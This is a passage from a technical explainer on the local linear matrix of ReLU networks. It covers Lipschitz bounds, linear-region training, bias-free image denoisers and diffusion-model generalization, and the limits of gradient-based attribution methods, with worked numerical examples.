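In the worked network, the constant is 3.16 for a ball around $x$ that stays within the region, and 5.70 once the radius exceeds 0.27. The same idea also bounds how fast the margin changes, which is at most $\sqrt{62} \approx 7.87$ in any ball around $x$ of radius between 0.27 and 0.70. The margin at $x$ is 3, so there can't be a tie within $3/7.87 \approx 0.38$ of $x$. This guaranteed distance is well below the true distance of 0.64, but larger than the 0.27 given by the nearest wall alone.

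Finding the maximum is hard because a ball can overlap an enormous number of regions, and any of them could have the largest gain. Earlier work showed that computing it exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean distance. Jordan and Dimakis prove that even approximating it roughly is hard for two other measures of distance. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

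Their exact method, LipMIP, represents each unit's state with a variable that is 0 or 1 and passes the problem to a standard optimization solver. It can take exponential time, but it works on small networks, where it can be used to measure the errors of faster methods. The table gives those errors for networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units.

| Method | Type of result | Error, MNIST 1s and 7s | Error, synthetic data |
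|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient among random points | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate without a guarantee | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional unit states | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

Sampling gradients misses the worst regions, so its estimates are much too low. The product of layer norms is instant to compute but was about 3 times too high on MNIST and 11 times too high on the synthetic data. Part of that excess comes from the square root of the number of inputs, a factor Jordan and Dimakis need to convert from Euclidean length to their measure of distance. The worked network needs no conversion, but its product is still 11.5, while the largest gain in any region is 5.70, because the layers' strongest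 directions don't line up.

Jordan and Dimakis also used the exact values to check how training affects the Lipschitz constant. On a synthetic dataset, it rose during training, and it was larger with weight decay than with no regularization. Training on adversarial examples was the most effective way to keep it low. The faster estimates became less accurate during training, so comparisons based on them could have been misleading. LipMIP took about 70 seconds on average for the MNIST networks, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect it to scale to large image classifiers.

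Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound on this constant by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, and give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. The computation is too large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller model that behaves identically near the chosen input.

### Training for larger regions

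The exact statements in this section hold only up to the nearest wall of the input's linear region, which is very close in an ordinary network. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured this distance for a fully connected MNIST classifier and found a median of 0.0006 over the test images. For comparison, changing one pixel from black to white is a step of length 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

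They then trained networks to push the walls away from the data. Directly maximizing the smallest ratio $|z|/|r|$ of pre-activation to gradient length is awkward, because that objective depends on a single unit at a time. They used a smoother penalty that averages

$$|r|^2 + C\,\max(0,\, 1 - |z|)$$

over all units, which favours short gradients and pre-activations away from zero. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two. With a cheap approximation of the gradient term, a training step took about twice as long as usual.

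| MNIST network | Accuracy | Median distance to the nearest wall | Linear regions occupied by 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Penalty with $C = 0.25$ | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Penalty with $C = 1$ | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

After ordinary training, no two test images shared a linear region. With the weaker penalty, the few images that shared one always had the same label. With the stronger penalty, some regions contained different digits that look alike, such as 1s and 7s, so a single affine map had to separate them.

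The penalty helped much less on a realistic network, an 18-layer ResNet classifying photographs into 256 categories. Finding the distance to the nearest boundary between linear regions took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient of the correct class's logit changed within a small box around each image. The penalty reduced the median change by about 6%, both for random points in the box and for the worst point they could find, with nearly the same accuracy. The largest change fell by 29%.

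Lee and colleagues point out that a stable gradient isn't the same as robustness to adversarial examples. A gradient can be constant over a wide region but large enough that a short step along it changes the class. The penalty also shortens the hidden units' gradients, which may improve robustness, but the paper's experiments measured stability, not resistance to attack.

The singular values at one input also poorly predict how stable the matrix is nearby. Katende compared the entropy of the Jacobian's singular values with how much the predicted class's gradient changed under small noise, and found only weak correlations on MNIST and CIFAR. The spectrum of $A_x$ contains no information about where the boundaries between linear regions are or how much the matrix changes across them.

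## What has the local matrix shown about image denoisers?

An image denoiser takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. The input and output have the same number of pixels, so the local matrix is square and we can display any row or column as an image. Row $i$ holds the weights that produce output pixel $i$, and column $j$ shows how a change in input pixel $j$ affects the output. The left and right singular vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, are also images, so we can compare them directly. We can't do this for a classifier, because its $u_i$ have one entry per logit instead of one per pixel.

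To train a denoiser, researchers add Gaussian noise $n$ to a clean image $x_0$, independently at each pixel and with standard deviation $s$. The network receives the noisy image $x = x_0 + n$, and training minimizes the average squared distance between its output $f(x)$ and $x_0$.

### Noise levels the network has never seen

Mohan and colleagues began with ordinary denoisers, which have biases. The part of the image that such a network removes is

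$$x - f(x) = (I - A_x)\,x - b_x,$$

and for a good denoiser this should be close to the noise. They measured the size of this removed part and the size of the local bias for a 20-layer convolutional network called DnCNN, averaging over 100 small patches of photographs. At noise levels from the training range, the local bias was small and the matrix did nearly all the work. Beyond that range, the local bias grew explosively and the network removed much less than the actual noise.

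They then removed every additive constant and retrained the networks. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, a bias-free DnCNN trained only on noise levels up to 10 still achieved state-of-the-art performance at noise level 90, where the ordinary version did poorly. The same contrast appeared in three other designs: a recurrent network, a UNet (which processes the image at several resolutions) and a simplified DenseNet, in which every block after the first receives the original noisy image along with the previous block's output. The retraining is stronger evidence that the biases caused the poor performance than the growth of $b_x$, which could have been a by-product of some other failure.

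The scaling property of bias-free networks may partly explain the improvement. Because $f(x) = 9\,f(x/9)$, denoising an image with noise of 90 is equivalent to dividing it by 9, denoising the result, which has noise of 10, and multiplying the output by 9. The network was trained on that lower noise level, and although the scaled image has only a ninth of the contrast, photographs contain many low-contrast patches. The scaling property isn't enough on its own, since a network that returns its input unchanged also has it and removes no noise. Mohan and colleagues say their results show only that biases prevent this generalization, not how networks achieve it without them.

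The benefit extended to uniformly distributed noise. In preliminary tests on blurred, noisy images, bias-free networks handled new noise levels but not new amounts of blur.

### Rows as adaptive filters

In a denoiser without biases, each output pixel is the dot product of one row of $A_x$ with the noisy image. Mohan and colleagues displayed these rows for a few pixels in several images. Each row summed to one, so the network computes a weighted average of noisy pixels, though some weights were negative. In a smooth area, the weights spread over the area around the pixel. Near an edge, they were mostly on the pixel's side of the edge, which reduces noise without blurring the edge.

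The filters also widened as the noise increased. Averaging $m$ pixels with independent noise divides the noise variance by $m$, so removing stronger noise requires averaging more pixels. The Wiener filter, the classical solution from the 1940s, also widens with noise but uses one filter shape for the whole image. The denoiser uses a different filter for every pixel, and these change with the image.

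### A projection that depends on the image

Mohan and colleagues also computed the SVD of the bias-free DnCNN's matrix for ten natural images with noise of 50, using 40×40-pixel patches, so each matrix was 1,600×1,600. Most singular values were close to zero. For the others, the left and right singular vectors were nearly the same, so the matrix was approximately symmetric and roughly scaled each of these directions by its singular value. If the vectors matched exactly and every singular value were 0 or 1, the matrix would be a projection onto a subspace. The actual matrices came fairly close to this. The architecture doesn't force the low rank, because every hidden layer of DnCNN has 64 channels at each pixel, far more units than inputs.

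Displayed as images, the singular vectors with sizeable singular values showed features of the clean picture, while those with near-zero values looked like unstructured noise. The other three architectures gave similar results.

As an effective dimension, Mohan and colleagues used

$$d = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 = \|A_x\|_F^2,$$

which equals the rank if the matrix is an exact projection. By the formula for average sensitivity, the noise that remains after denoising has expected squared length $s^2 d$. On average, $d$ fell roughly as $1/s$. The subspace for each noise level contained almost all of the clean image, and the subspaces were nested: the one for the lowest noise level contained more than 95% of each of the others. With more noise, the network keeps fewer features, and it drops the weakest ones first.

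This explains how the error depends on the noise. If $A_x$ leaves the clean image nearly unchanged, the error is approximately $A_x n$, with expected squared length

$$s^2 d \approx s^2 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{s} = \alpha s$$

for some constant $\alpha$. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the squared error, whereas a projection onto a fixed subspace would quadruple it. The calculation treats $A_x$ as fixed, although the noise helps determine which units are active. The measured errors still followed the predicted trend.

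In a bias-free network, $d$ can depend only on the noise relative to the image's contrast, because multiplying the input by a positive constant leaves $A_x$ unchanged. The $1/s$ trend must stop at low noise, since $d$ would otherwise exceed 1,600.

### The ideal denoiser and its uncertainty

A noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, some more probable than others. The denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns their mean, $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x]$. Its Jacobian measures how much uncertainty about the clean image remains:

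$$J^*(x) = \frac{1}{s^2}\operatorname{Cov}(x_0 \mid x).$$

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, use this older result to interpret trained networks. The proof takes two steps. For Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(x_0 \mid x) = \frac{x_0 - \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x]}{s^2}.$$

The derivative of the mean $\int x_0\, p(x_0 \mid x)\, dx_0$ is then the average of the product of $x_0$ and this expression, which equals the covariance divided by $s^2$.

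A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so a good denoiser should have a nearly symmetric Jacobian. However, the identity linking the Jacobian to a covariance matrix holds only for the ideal denoiser, and a small denoising error doesn't guarantee that a network's derivatives are close to the ideal ones.

For Gaussian data with covariance $\Sigma$, the ideal Jacobian has the closed form $\Sigma(\Sigma + s^2 I)^{-1}$, as *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) recalls in a study of memorization. Take images of just two pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 5, and a covariance of 4 between them. The ideal matrices for noise variances of 1 and 9 are

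$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With more noise, each output pixel relies relatively more on its neighbour, as with the widening filters above. The eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ in both cases. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 at the lower noise level and 0.5 and 0.1 at the higher one, so the matrix shrinks the input more along the direction in which the data vary less. The matrix in this example is the same for every input, but a denoising network can adapt the eigenvectors and eigenvalues to the image.

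The ideal squared error is $s^2$ times the average sum of the eigenvalues, or 1.4 in the example when the noise variance is 1. Leftover noise, $s^2 d$, contributes 1.06, and shrinking the image contributes the other 0.34. Mohan and colleagues' estimate leaves out this second part, which is zero if the matrix is a projection onto a subspace that contains the clean image.

The eigenvalues of an ideal denoiser's local matrix can exceed 1. For example, consider a single pixel that is either $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, observed with noise of variance 0.25. When the noisy input is $x = 0$, both values are equally likely, so the remaining variance is 1. The slope of the ideal denoiser is this variance divided by the noise variance, which is 4. A small change in the input therefore moves the estimate about four times as far, towards one of the two values. For such ambiguous inputs, it is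 wrong to describe the denoiser as a projection or as shrinkage.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also explain why training favours a low effective rank. For an image with $N$ pixels, the average squared error of any reasonably smooth denoiser equals

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|x - f(x)|^2 + 2s^2 \operatorname{tr} J(x)\,\bigr] - s^2 N,$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr} J$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and so of the eigenvalues. Returning the input unchanged makes the first term zero but gives the largest trace of any projection, $N$. To reduce the error, the network has to stop responding to some directions, while still staying close enough to the input to keep the picture.

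### Waves that follow the shapes in a picture

Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and applying a denoiser many times. Their main denoiser was a bias-free ReLU UNet trained on up to 100,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 80×80 pixels. Treating its nearly symmetric matrix as symmetric, they wrote the output as

$$f(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k^{\mathsf T} x)\, e_k,$$

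where the eigenvectors $e_k$ and the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ both depend on $x$. The network expresses the noisy image in the basis of the $e_k$ and shrinks each coefficient by its own factor.

The basis vectors oscillated along the image's contours and across smooth regions such as a cheek, and those with smaller eigenvalues oscillated faster. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. A few of its vectors captured most of the clean face, and the eigenvalues, which act as shrinkage factors, fell quickly for the rest.

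This account also fits the $1/s$ trend. If the clean image's $k$th squared coefficient falls as $1/k^{\alpha+1}$, the number of coefficients above the noise scales as $s^{-2/(\alpha+1)}$, which is $1/s$ for $\alpha = 1$.

To find out whether the waves come from the photographs or from the network, they trained denoisers on artificial images:

- On smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which theory says that a similar basis is nearly optimal, the networks learned such a basis and their errors fell at close to the best possible rate.
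- On disks that varied only in position, size and two brightness values, the ideal matrix at low noise has just five eigenvalues that matter. The network found those five directions but also kept some unnecessary waves, and it kept more of them as the noise decreased.
- On faces whose pixels had all been rearranged in the same random way, the network did much worse than on normal faces, although an ideal denoiser would do equally well on both.

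The disks and the shuffled faces are the most informative, because the network's bias made it worse at denoising them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that the waves come from the convolutions and that the ReLUs adapt them to the image, but they don't formally define the class of bases.

### Memorizing and generalizing

The same network can memorize its training images or generalize from them, depending on how many there are. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-duplicate faces, trained pairs of denoisers on separate sets of the remaining images, and generated images from both denoisers in each pair using the same starting noise.

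Trained on up to 100 faces each, the networks reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, the results resembled distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that weren't in either training set, and their errors on training and test images matched. Some starting points still led to two different faces.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes this agreement for linear denoisers, which use only the covariance of their training images. Two such denoisers trained on different images disagree about the overall layout at high noise and about fine details at low noise, and they disagree less as the training sets grow. They disagree most in directions where the variance of the data roughly matches an adjusted noise variance. The shrinkage factor $v/(v + s^2)$ makes this plausible, because a given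 percentage error in the variance $v$ changes the factor most when $v = s^2$. So part of the agreement doesn't require a harmonic basis.

*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) challenges the wider claim that such a basis explains generalization. They found harmonic eigenvectors in a standard colour UNet trained on 100,000 images, but not in a diffusion transformer, a design that many recent image generators use. The transformer's eigenvectors were sparse and looked random, whether it had trained on 10 images or 100,000. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had a smaller gap between training and test performance than the UNet.

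A denoiser can therefore generalize without visible harmonics. The pictures are weaker evidence that the two networks have very different Jacobians, because a small change in a matrix can make eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues look quite different. A better test would compare the matrices themselves, or the subspaces that their leading eigenvectors span.

An and colleagues attribute the transformer's generalization to locality. With more training data, each position in the image drew mostly on its neighbours, and forcing the early layers to be local reduced the gap further. Researchers disagree about whether locality comes from the network or the data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) assumes it comes from the network. If each pixel depends only on its neighbourhood, distant parts of a generated picture can follow different training images,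 which allows an enormous number of new combinations.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the locality comes from the photographs. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen, because the ideal matrix is diagonal when the pixels are uncorrelated, whatever the architecture. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) agrees, and adds that the data's principal components determine the pattern of sensitivity and can make it far from local. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), however, reports that neither the data's statistics nor locality is enough to explain what diffusion models generate, and that each architecture leads to its own distribution of images. The shuffled faces support a role for the architecture, since shuffling changes which pixels are neighbours but keeps every correlation.

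### Do better image generators have larger eigenvalues?

In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) compared three transformers trained on ImageNet, one small and two large. They used a version of power iteration to compute the Jacobian's ten leading eigenvalues at 100 images for each of 19 noise levels. The models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, most clearly at high and medium noise, although the models' denoising errors were hard to tell apart.

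Three models are too few to establish a general rule, so Graikos and colleagues also changed the eigenvalues while training the smallest architecture. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Strengthening the response along the network's own error, which lies mostly in the leading directions, lowered FID from 59.8 to 54.4. Weakening the response to random perturbations instead lowered it to 56.1, and doing both lowered it to 52.4. With strong guidance, which pushes generated images towards a requested class, doing both lowered FID only from 13.0 to 12.3.

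These results fit the covariance identity. Where several very different clean images are plausible, an ideal denoiser's local matrix has large eigenvalues, and a network that responds too weakly generates similar images from different noise. But the data determine how large the eigenvalues should be, so increasing them helps only up to a point. In the experiments, the strongest amplification gave a worse FID than a moderate one, and too strong a penalty on random perturbations was worse than none.

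These models work on compressed images and aren't ReLU networks, so their Jacobians describe only how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input doesn't generally give the output.

### How much carries over to other tasks?

The near-symmetry is special to removing noise. If the input is a blurred image plus noise, $x = Hx_0 + n$, where $H$ is the blurring matrix, the same derivation gives

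$$J^*(x) = \frac{1}{s^2}\operatorname{Cov}(x_0 \mid x)\,H^{\mathsf T},$$

and this product usually isn't symmetric. Even an ideal network then has different input and output directions, and reading its matrix as a projection would be wrong.

The rows of a classifier's local matrix are also images, but the classifier doesn't output a clean image to compare them with, and there is no reason to expect the matrix's singular values to be near 0 or 1.

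Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, found a more direct connection by training one network to do both tasks. If $D(x)$ is the ideal denoised image and $D_c(x)$ the ideal one when the class $c$ is known, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \frac{D_c(x) - D(x)}{s^2}.$$

The left side is the direction that raises the log-probability of class $c$ fastest. In a ReLU classifier, it is the row of $A_x$ for that class minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. For an ideal classifier of noisy images, this difference shows which details a denoiser would add if it were told the class.

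Those details can be faint. In Thiry and Guth's example, a small photograph with noise of 50, the two denoised images looked alike, and their difference had to be magnified 500 times for display. The leading eigenvectors of the same network's denoising Jacobian showed large features of the photograph. A network's denoising matrix can therefore have a lot of recognizable structure while the gradient for its predicted class contains only what the class label adds to the picture.

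## Does the local matrix explain a prediction?

Every logit of a ReLU classifier is an exact sum of the input coordinates, each multiplied by its entry in the local matrix, and the local bias. For the worked network at $x = (2, 1, 1)$, the terms are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 4 & 0 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the last column is the local bias and the rows add up to the outputs, 2 and 5. It is tempting to read the second row as an explanation: the second class scored 5 because the first input contributed 4 and the third contributed 2, while the biases took away 1.

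An attribution method gives each input coordinate a score, and a saliency map displays those scores as an image. The simplest map is a row of $A_x$, the gradient of one logit. Multiplying this row by the input, entry by entry, gives gradient×input, which is the table above without its last column. The gradient measures how much the logit would change per unit of input, while gradient×input gives each coordinate's term in the sum that makes up the current logit. In the example, the second logit has slope 2 in both the first and third inputs, but gradient×input gives the first twice the score because its value is twice as large.

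A prediction depends on how the logits compare, so it's usually better to look at the difference of two rows. Here the difference is $(2, 0, 1, 0)$, which adds up to the margin of 3. If both logits had an extra term $10x_2$, the second input would dominate both rows without affecting the predicted class.

### Dividing up the bias

Gradient×input leaves out the last column, which can be large in a deep network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, keep it and divide it among the units. For a network with one output,

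$$f(x) = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,x_j + \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}\,b_k,$$

where $k$ runs over all the biases in the network. The second sum is the local bias. For the second logit of the worked network, the bias of the second first-layer unit contributes $2 \times (-1) = -2$ and the output bias contributes $1$, so the $-1$ in the table conceals two amounts of opposite sign. The stored means in batch normalization also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones.

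The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ illustrates the benefit of the full decomposition. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so gradient×input gives the input no credit and leaves the output unexplained. The full decomposition assigns the whole output to the leading constant 1. That attribution adds up correctly, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 and not 0. The natural answer is that $x$ is large, which requires comparing $x$ with some other input.

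In a convolutional network, each filter applies its bias at every position, so its scores form a small image. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these images into a single saliency map called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each image to lie between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the input, and add the results to a gradient×input map treated in the same way. They report that FullGrad did better than existing methods in two tests, one that removes pixels and records the effect on the output, and another that removes pixels and retrains the network. But after this processing, the terms no longer sum exactly to the output. Taking absolute values removes the signs, and rescaling makes a filter with tiny contributions count as much as one with large contributions. The test results are therefore evidence for the processed map but not for the exact sum.

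### Why one score per input is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no saliency map can in general have both weak dependence and completeness, two properties that people want from it. Weak dependence means that the scores within a linear region depend only on that region's weights and bias, so they are constant there. Completeness means that a fixed rule, the same for every network, can recover $f(x)$ from the scores and $x$.

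The idea of the proof is to count parameters. On one region the network is $w^{\mathsf T}x + b$, which has $D + 1$ parameters if there are $D$ inputs. If the scores are constant there and also complete, the same $D$ numbers must give the right output at every point of the region. Those outputs determine $w$ and $b$, so $D$ scores would have to encode $D + 1$ independent numbers. (The scores have to depend continuously on $w$ and $b$ for this counting to work, since otherwise one could interleave the digits of two numbers to store both in one. No practical method does that.)

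With one input, for example, the gradient is 3 for both $3x$ and $3x + 2$, so it can't account for both outputs. Using the output itself as the score would account for both, but that score changes with $x$. The conflict disappears in a bias-free network, where the $D$ weights are enough, or if the explanation can include one extra number for the bias, as the table does.

Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, keeps completeness and gives up constancy. It moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in each coordinate. This uses the same average matrix that gives the exact output change for a step across several walls. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which the result looks odd. Their function has jumps, which a ReLU network can't produce, but the continuous function

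$$f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

gives the same numbers. It equals $3x_1 + x_2$ whenever both inputs exceed 1. With the baseline at zero, integrated gradients assigns the two inputs $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2, 2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The more important input changes from the second to the first, although the local map is identical at all three points.

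I don't think this makes the scores wrong, but they reflect the whole path, including the early part where the second input had the larger weight. The gradient is needed to see what the network responds to at $x$.

### The case for the local map

Many explanation methods train a simpler model to imitate the network, or fit one to its outputs at nearby inputs, but neither approach guarantees that the explanation matches what the network computes. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) propose using the local map instead. Their method, OpenBox, records the slope and intercept that each unit applies at $x$ and multiplies out the layers. It also works for piecewise linear activation functions other than ReLU. A network that ends in a softmax is a logistic regression within each region, and statisticians have long interpreted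 logistic regressions by their coefficients.

Chu and colleagues ask that explanations be exact and consistent. OpenBox is exact because its interpretable model is mathematically equivalent to the network. Consistency means that similar inputs get similar explanations, but OpenBox guarantees this only for inputs in the same region. This is a serious limit because the guarantee wouldn't apply to any two of the 10,000 test images in Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, which each fell in a different region. Chu and colleagues also report that networks trained with non-negative and sparse weights had much more meaningful features, which suggests that an exact explanation of an ordinary network can still be hard to understand.

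Armenta calls the table at the start of this section the knowledge matrix and makes a different argument for it. Rescaling a unit changes its activation but doesn't change the network's function or the matrix.

The opposite can also happen: the function can change near $x$ while every activation at $x$ stays the same. In the worked network, add 0.1 to each weight of the first hidden unit and subtract 0.4 from its bias. The coordinates of $x$ add up to 4, so the unit's pre-activation at $x$ is still 1, and nothing later in the network changes there either. But the table becomes

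$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 0.1 & 1.1 & -1.4 \\ 4.4 & 0.2 & 2.2 & -1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows still add up to 2 and 5, and the second input now affects both outputs. The hidden activations at one input therefore don't determine how the network behaves near that input.

The knowledge matrix also has the same shape for every classifier with the same inputs and classes. For standard ImageNet classifiers it is 1,000×150,529. Armenta could therefore measure the distance between the matrices of ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet directly. The last hidden layers of these networks cannot be compared this way, because they have 2,048 or 1,024 units with no natural correspondence between networks. Armenta then applied existing similarity measures for hidden activations to pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function. Eight of the measures returned a value, but none of those values indicated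 that the paired networks were equivalent.

This invariance requires the two functions to be exactly equal near $x$. Armenta proves that two networks of the same architecture can have outputs within any chosen tolerance of each other everywhere and still have knowledge matrices that are arbitrarily far apart at a given nonzero input. This is possible because two ReLU units can add a ramp that rises by 0.001 over a distance of one millionth, which barely affects the output but has a slope of 1,000.

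### Changes that the outputs do not show

Moving the input of the worked network from $(2, 1, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 0)$ changes neither the outputs nor any hidden activation, and the input stays in the same region. The table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 6 & 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third input has lost all its credit to the first. Armenta separates such changes from those that affect the outputs. Let $\Delta M$ be the change in the table, $\Delta f$ the change in the outputs, and $d$ the number of inputs. The visible part of $\Delta M$ spreads each output's change evenly over its row. The remainder, $Q$, has rows that add up to zero. The two parts are perpendicular, so

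$$\|\Delta M\|_F^2 = \frac{|\Delta f|^2}{d + 1} + \|Q\|_F^2.$$

In the example the outputs don't change, so the whole change is invisible.

Armenta summarizes a change by its coherence, $|\Delta f|^2 / \|\Delta M\|_F^2$, where $\Delta f$ is the change in the logits and $\Delta M$ is the change in the table. Changing a single input within a region gives a coherence of exactly 1, if the output responds at all. Changing $k$ inputs gives at most $k$, and less than 1 if their effects on the outputs largely cancel. For adversarial changes to ImageNet photographs, the median coherence was at most 0.23 for every attack on the three main networks. These attacks therefore typically changed the table more, relative to the change in the logits, than changing a single input within a region would.

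The ranking of attacks by coherence was nearly the same across six architectures. Armenta attributes this ranking to how far each attack pushes the image past the decision boundary. The change in the logits alone gave equally consistent rankings, as Armenta notes, so the matrix wasn't needed to find this consistency.

### When the exact sum misleads

One reason the table can move so much is that its entries jump at walls. At the worked network's nearest wall, the terms of the first output are approximately

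$$(2.07,\; 0,\; 0.86,\; -1) \quad\text{on the near side and}\quad (4.14,\; -2.36,\; -0.86,\; 1) \quad\text{on the far side.}$$

Both rows add up to 1.93. Armenta shows that crossing a wall never changes the row sums, because each crossing adds a table whose rows sum to zero. But the two rows are very different as explanations. An arbitrarily small step across the wall changes the second input from irrelevant to the largest contribution against the first class, and reverses the sign of the third input's contribution.

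The terms also depend on where the measurement scale of each input has its zero. Suppose someone records the first input as its excess over 2 and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. The network computes the same outputs for the same situation, but the table at $x$ becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first input's contributions of 2 and 4 have moved into the bias column. The same choice of zero arises in image classification whenever preprocessing subtracts an average brightness. Changing an input's unit doesn't change the contributions, because the coordinate and its slope change by reciprocal factors. The gradient does depend on the unit, but not on the choice of zero.

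Gradient×input gives no credit to an input whose value is zero, whatever the weights are. For example, a handwritten 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly by the gap between its two upper strokes. If that gap is black and black has the value 0, the gap gets no credit, even if the classifier relies on it and the gradient at those pixels is large.

A coordinate's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. In the table, the third input contributes 1 and 2 to the outputs at $x = (2, 1, 1)$, which would suggest that setting it to zero lowers them from $(2, 5)$ to $(1, 3)$. The outputs at $(2, 1, 0)$ are actually $(2, 2)$, a tie, because units switch between active and inactive as the input changes. This discrepancy matters for images, where the meaningful parts are groups of pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret mention a photograph of a bicycle, which stays recognizable without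 any one of its pixels but not without a whole wheel. We can't work out what the classifier would do without the wheel by adding up the wheel's contributions at the original photograph.

### Two practical tests

Armenta reports two failed attempts to use the knowledge matrix. One was to detect adversarial images, as an earlier paper had proposed. In the AlexNet and CIFAR-10 comparison mentioned earlier, ordinary activations from the last hidden layer outperformed the matrix with five of six detectors. They also did better against all 16 attacks, and at every rank from 16 to 512 when he compressed the representations by SVD.

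The other attempt looked for counterfactuals, changes to an image that would alter its predicted class. Armenta tried to find them from the matrix by linear programming, on three pretrained ImageNet networks, and failed in all 54 cases. A plausible reason is that a linear program treats the local map as valid well beyond the walls of its region. In the worked network, the local matrix likewise predicts a tie in a direction where none exists.

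These failures don't contradict the theorems. Activations that depend on how the weights are written can still be useful within a single fixed network, because its weights don't change between images. Armenta doesn't claim that the matrix gives good explanations, and he didn't run the standard tests of attribution quality.

### Softening the gates

If the trouble comes from units that switch abruptly, one could use smoother masks when computing the explanation. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) do this in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* without changing the network's predictions. They call the result a semantic pullback (an excitation pullback in an earlier version). A pullback maps an output direction $u$ back to the input as $A_x^{\mathsf T}u$, so for a ReLU network the ordinary pullback is the gradient.

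They are concerned about features that are only partly present. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1^{\mathsf T}x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2^{\mathsf T}x)$, a slightly negative $w_2^{\mathsf T}x$ removes $w_2$ from the gradient completely, even if $w_1$ and $w_2$ detect two parts of the same object. During the backward pass, they therefore replace each unit's mask entry with

$$\Phi(z/\tau),$$

where $z$ is the pre-activation, $\tau$ controls the amount of softening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the pre-activation at nearby inputs has a normal distribution with mean $z$ and standard deviation $\tau$, this is the probability that the unit is active. If the units also switched independently, the product of the softened factors would be the average local matrix in the neighbourhood. Real units don't switch independently,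 because they respond to the same input, so the product is only a rough approximation to that average.

For the worked network with $\tau = 1$, the softened matrix at $x$ is about

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.93 & -0.40 & 0.58 \\ 1.54 & 0.40 & 1.89 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second input's column, which was zero in $A_x$, now has entries with the same signs as in the region beyond the nearest wall. The sum is no longer exact. Even with the biases carried through the softened gates, the first row gives about 1.49 instead of 2.

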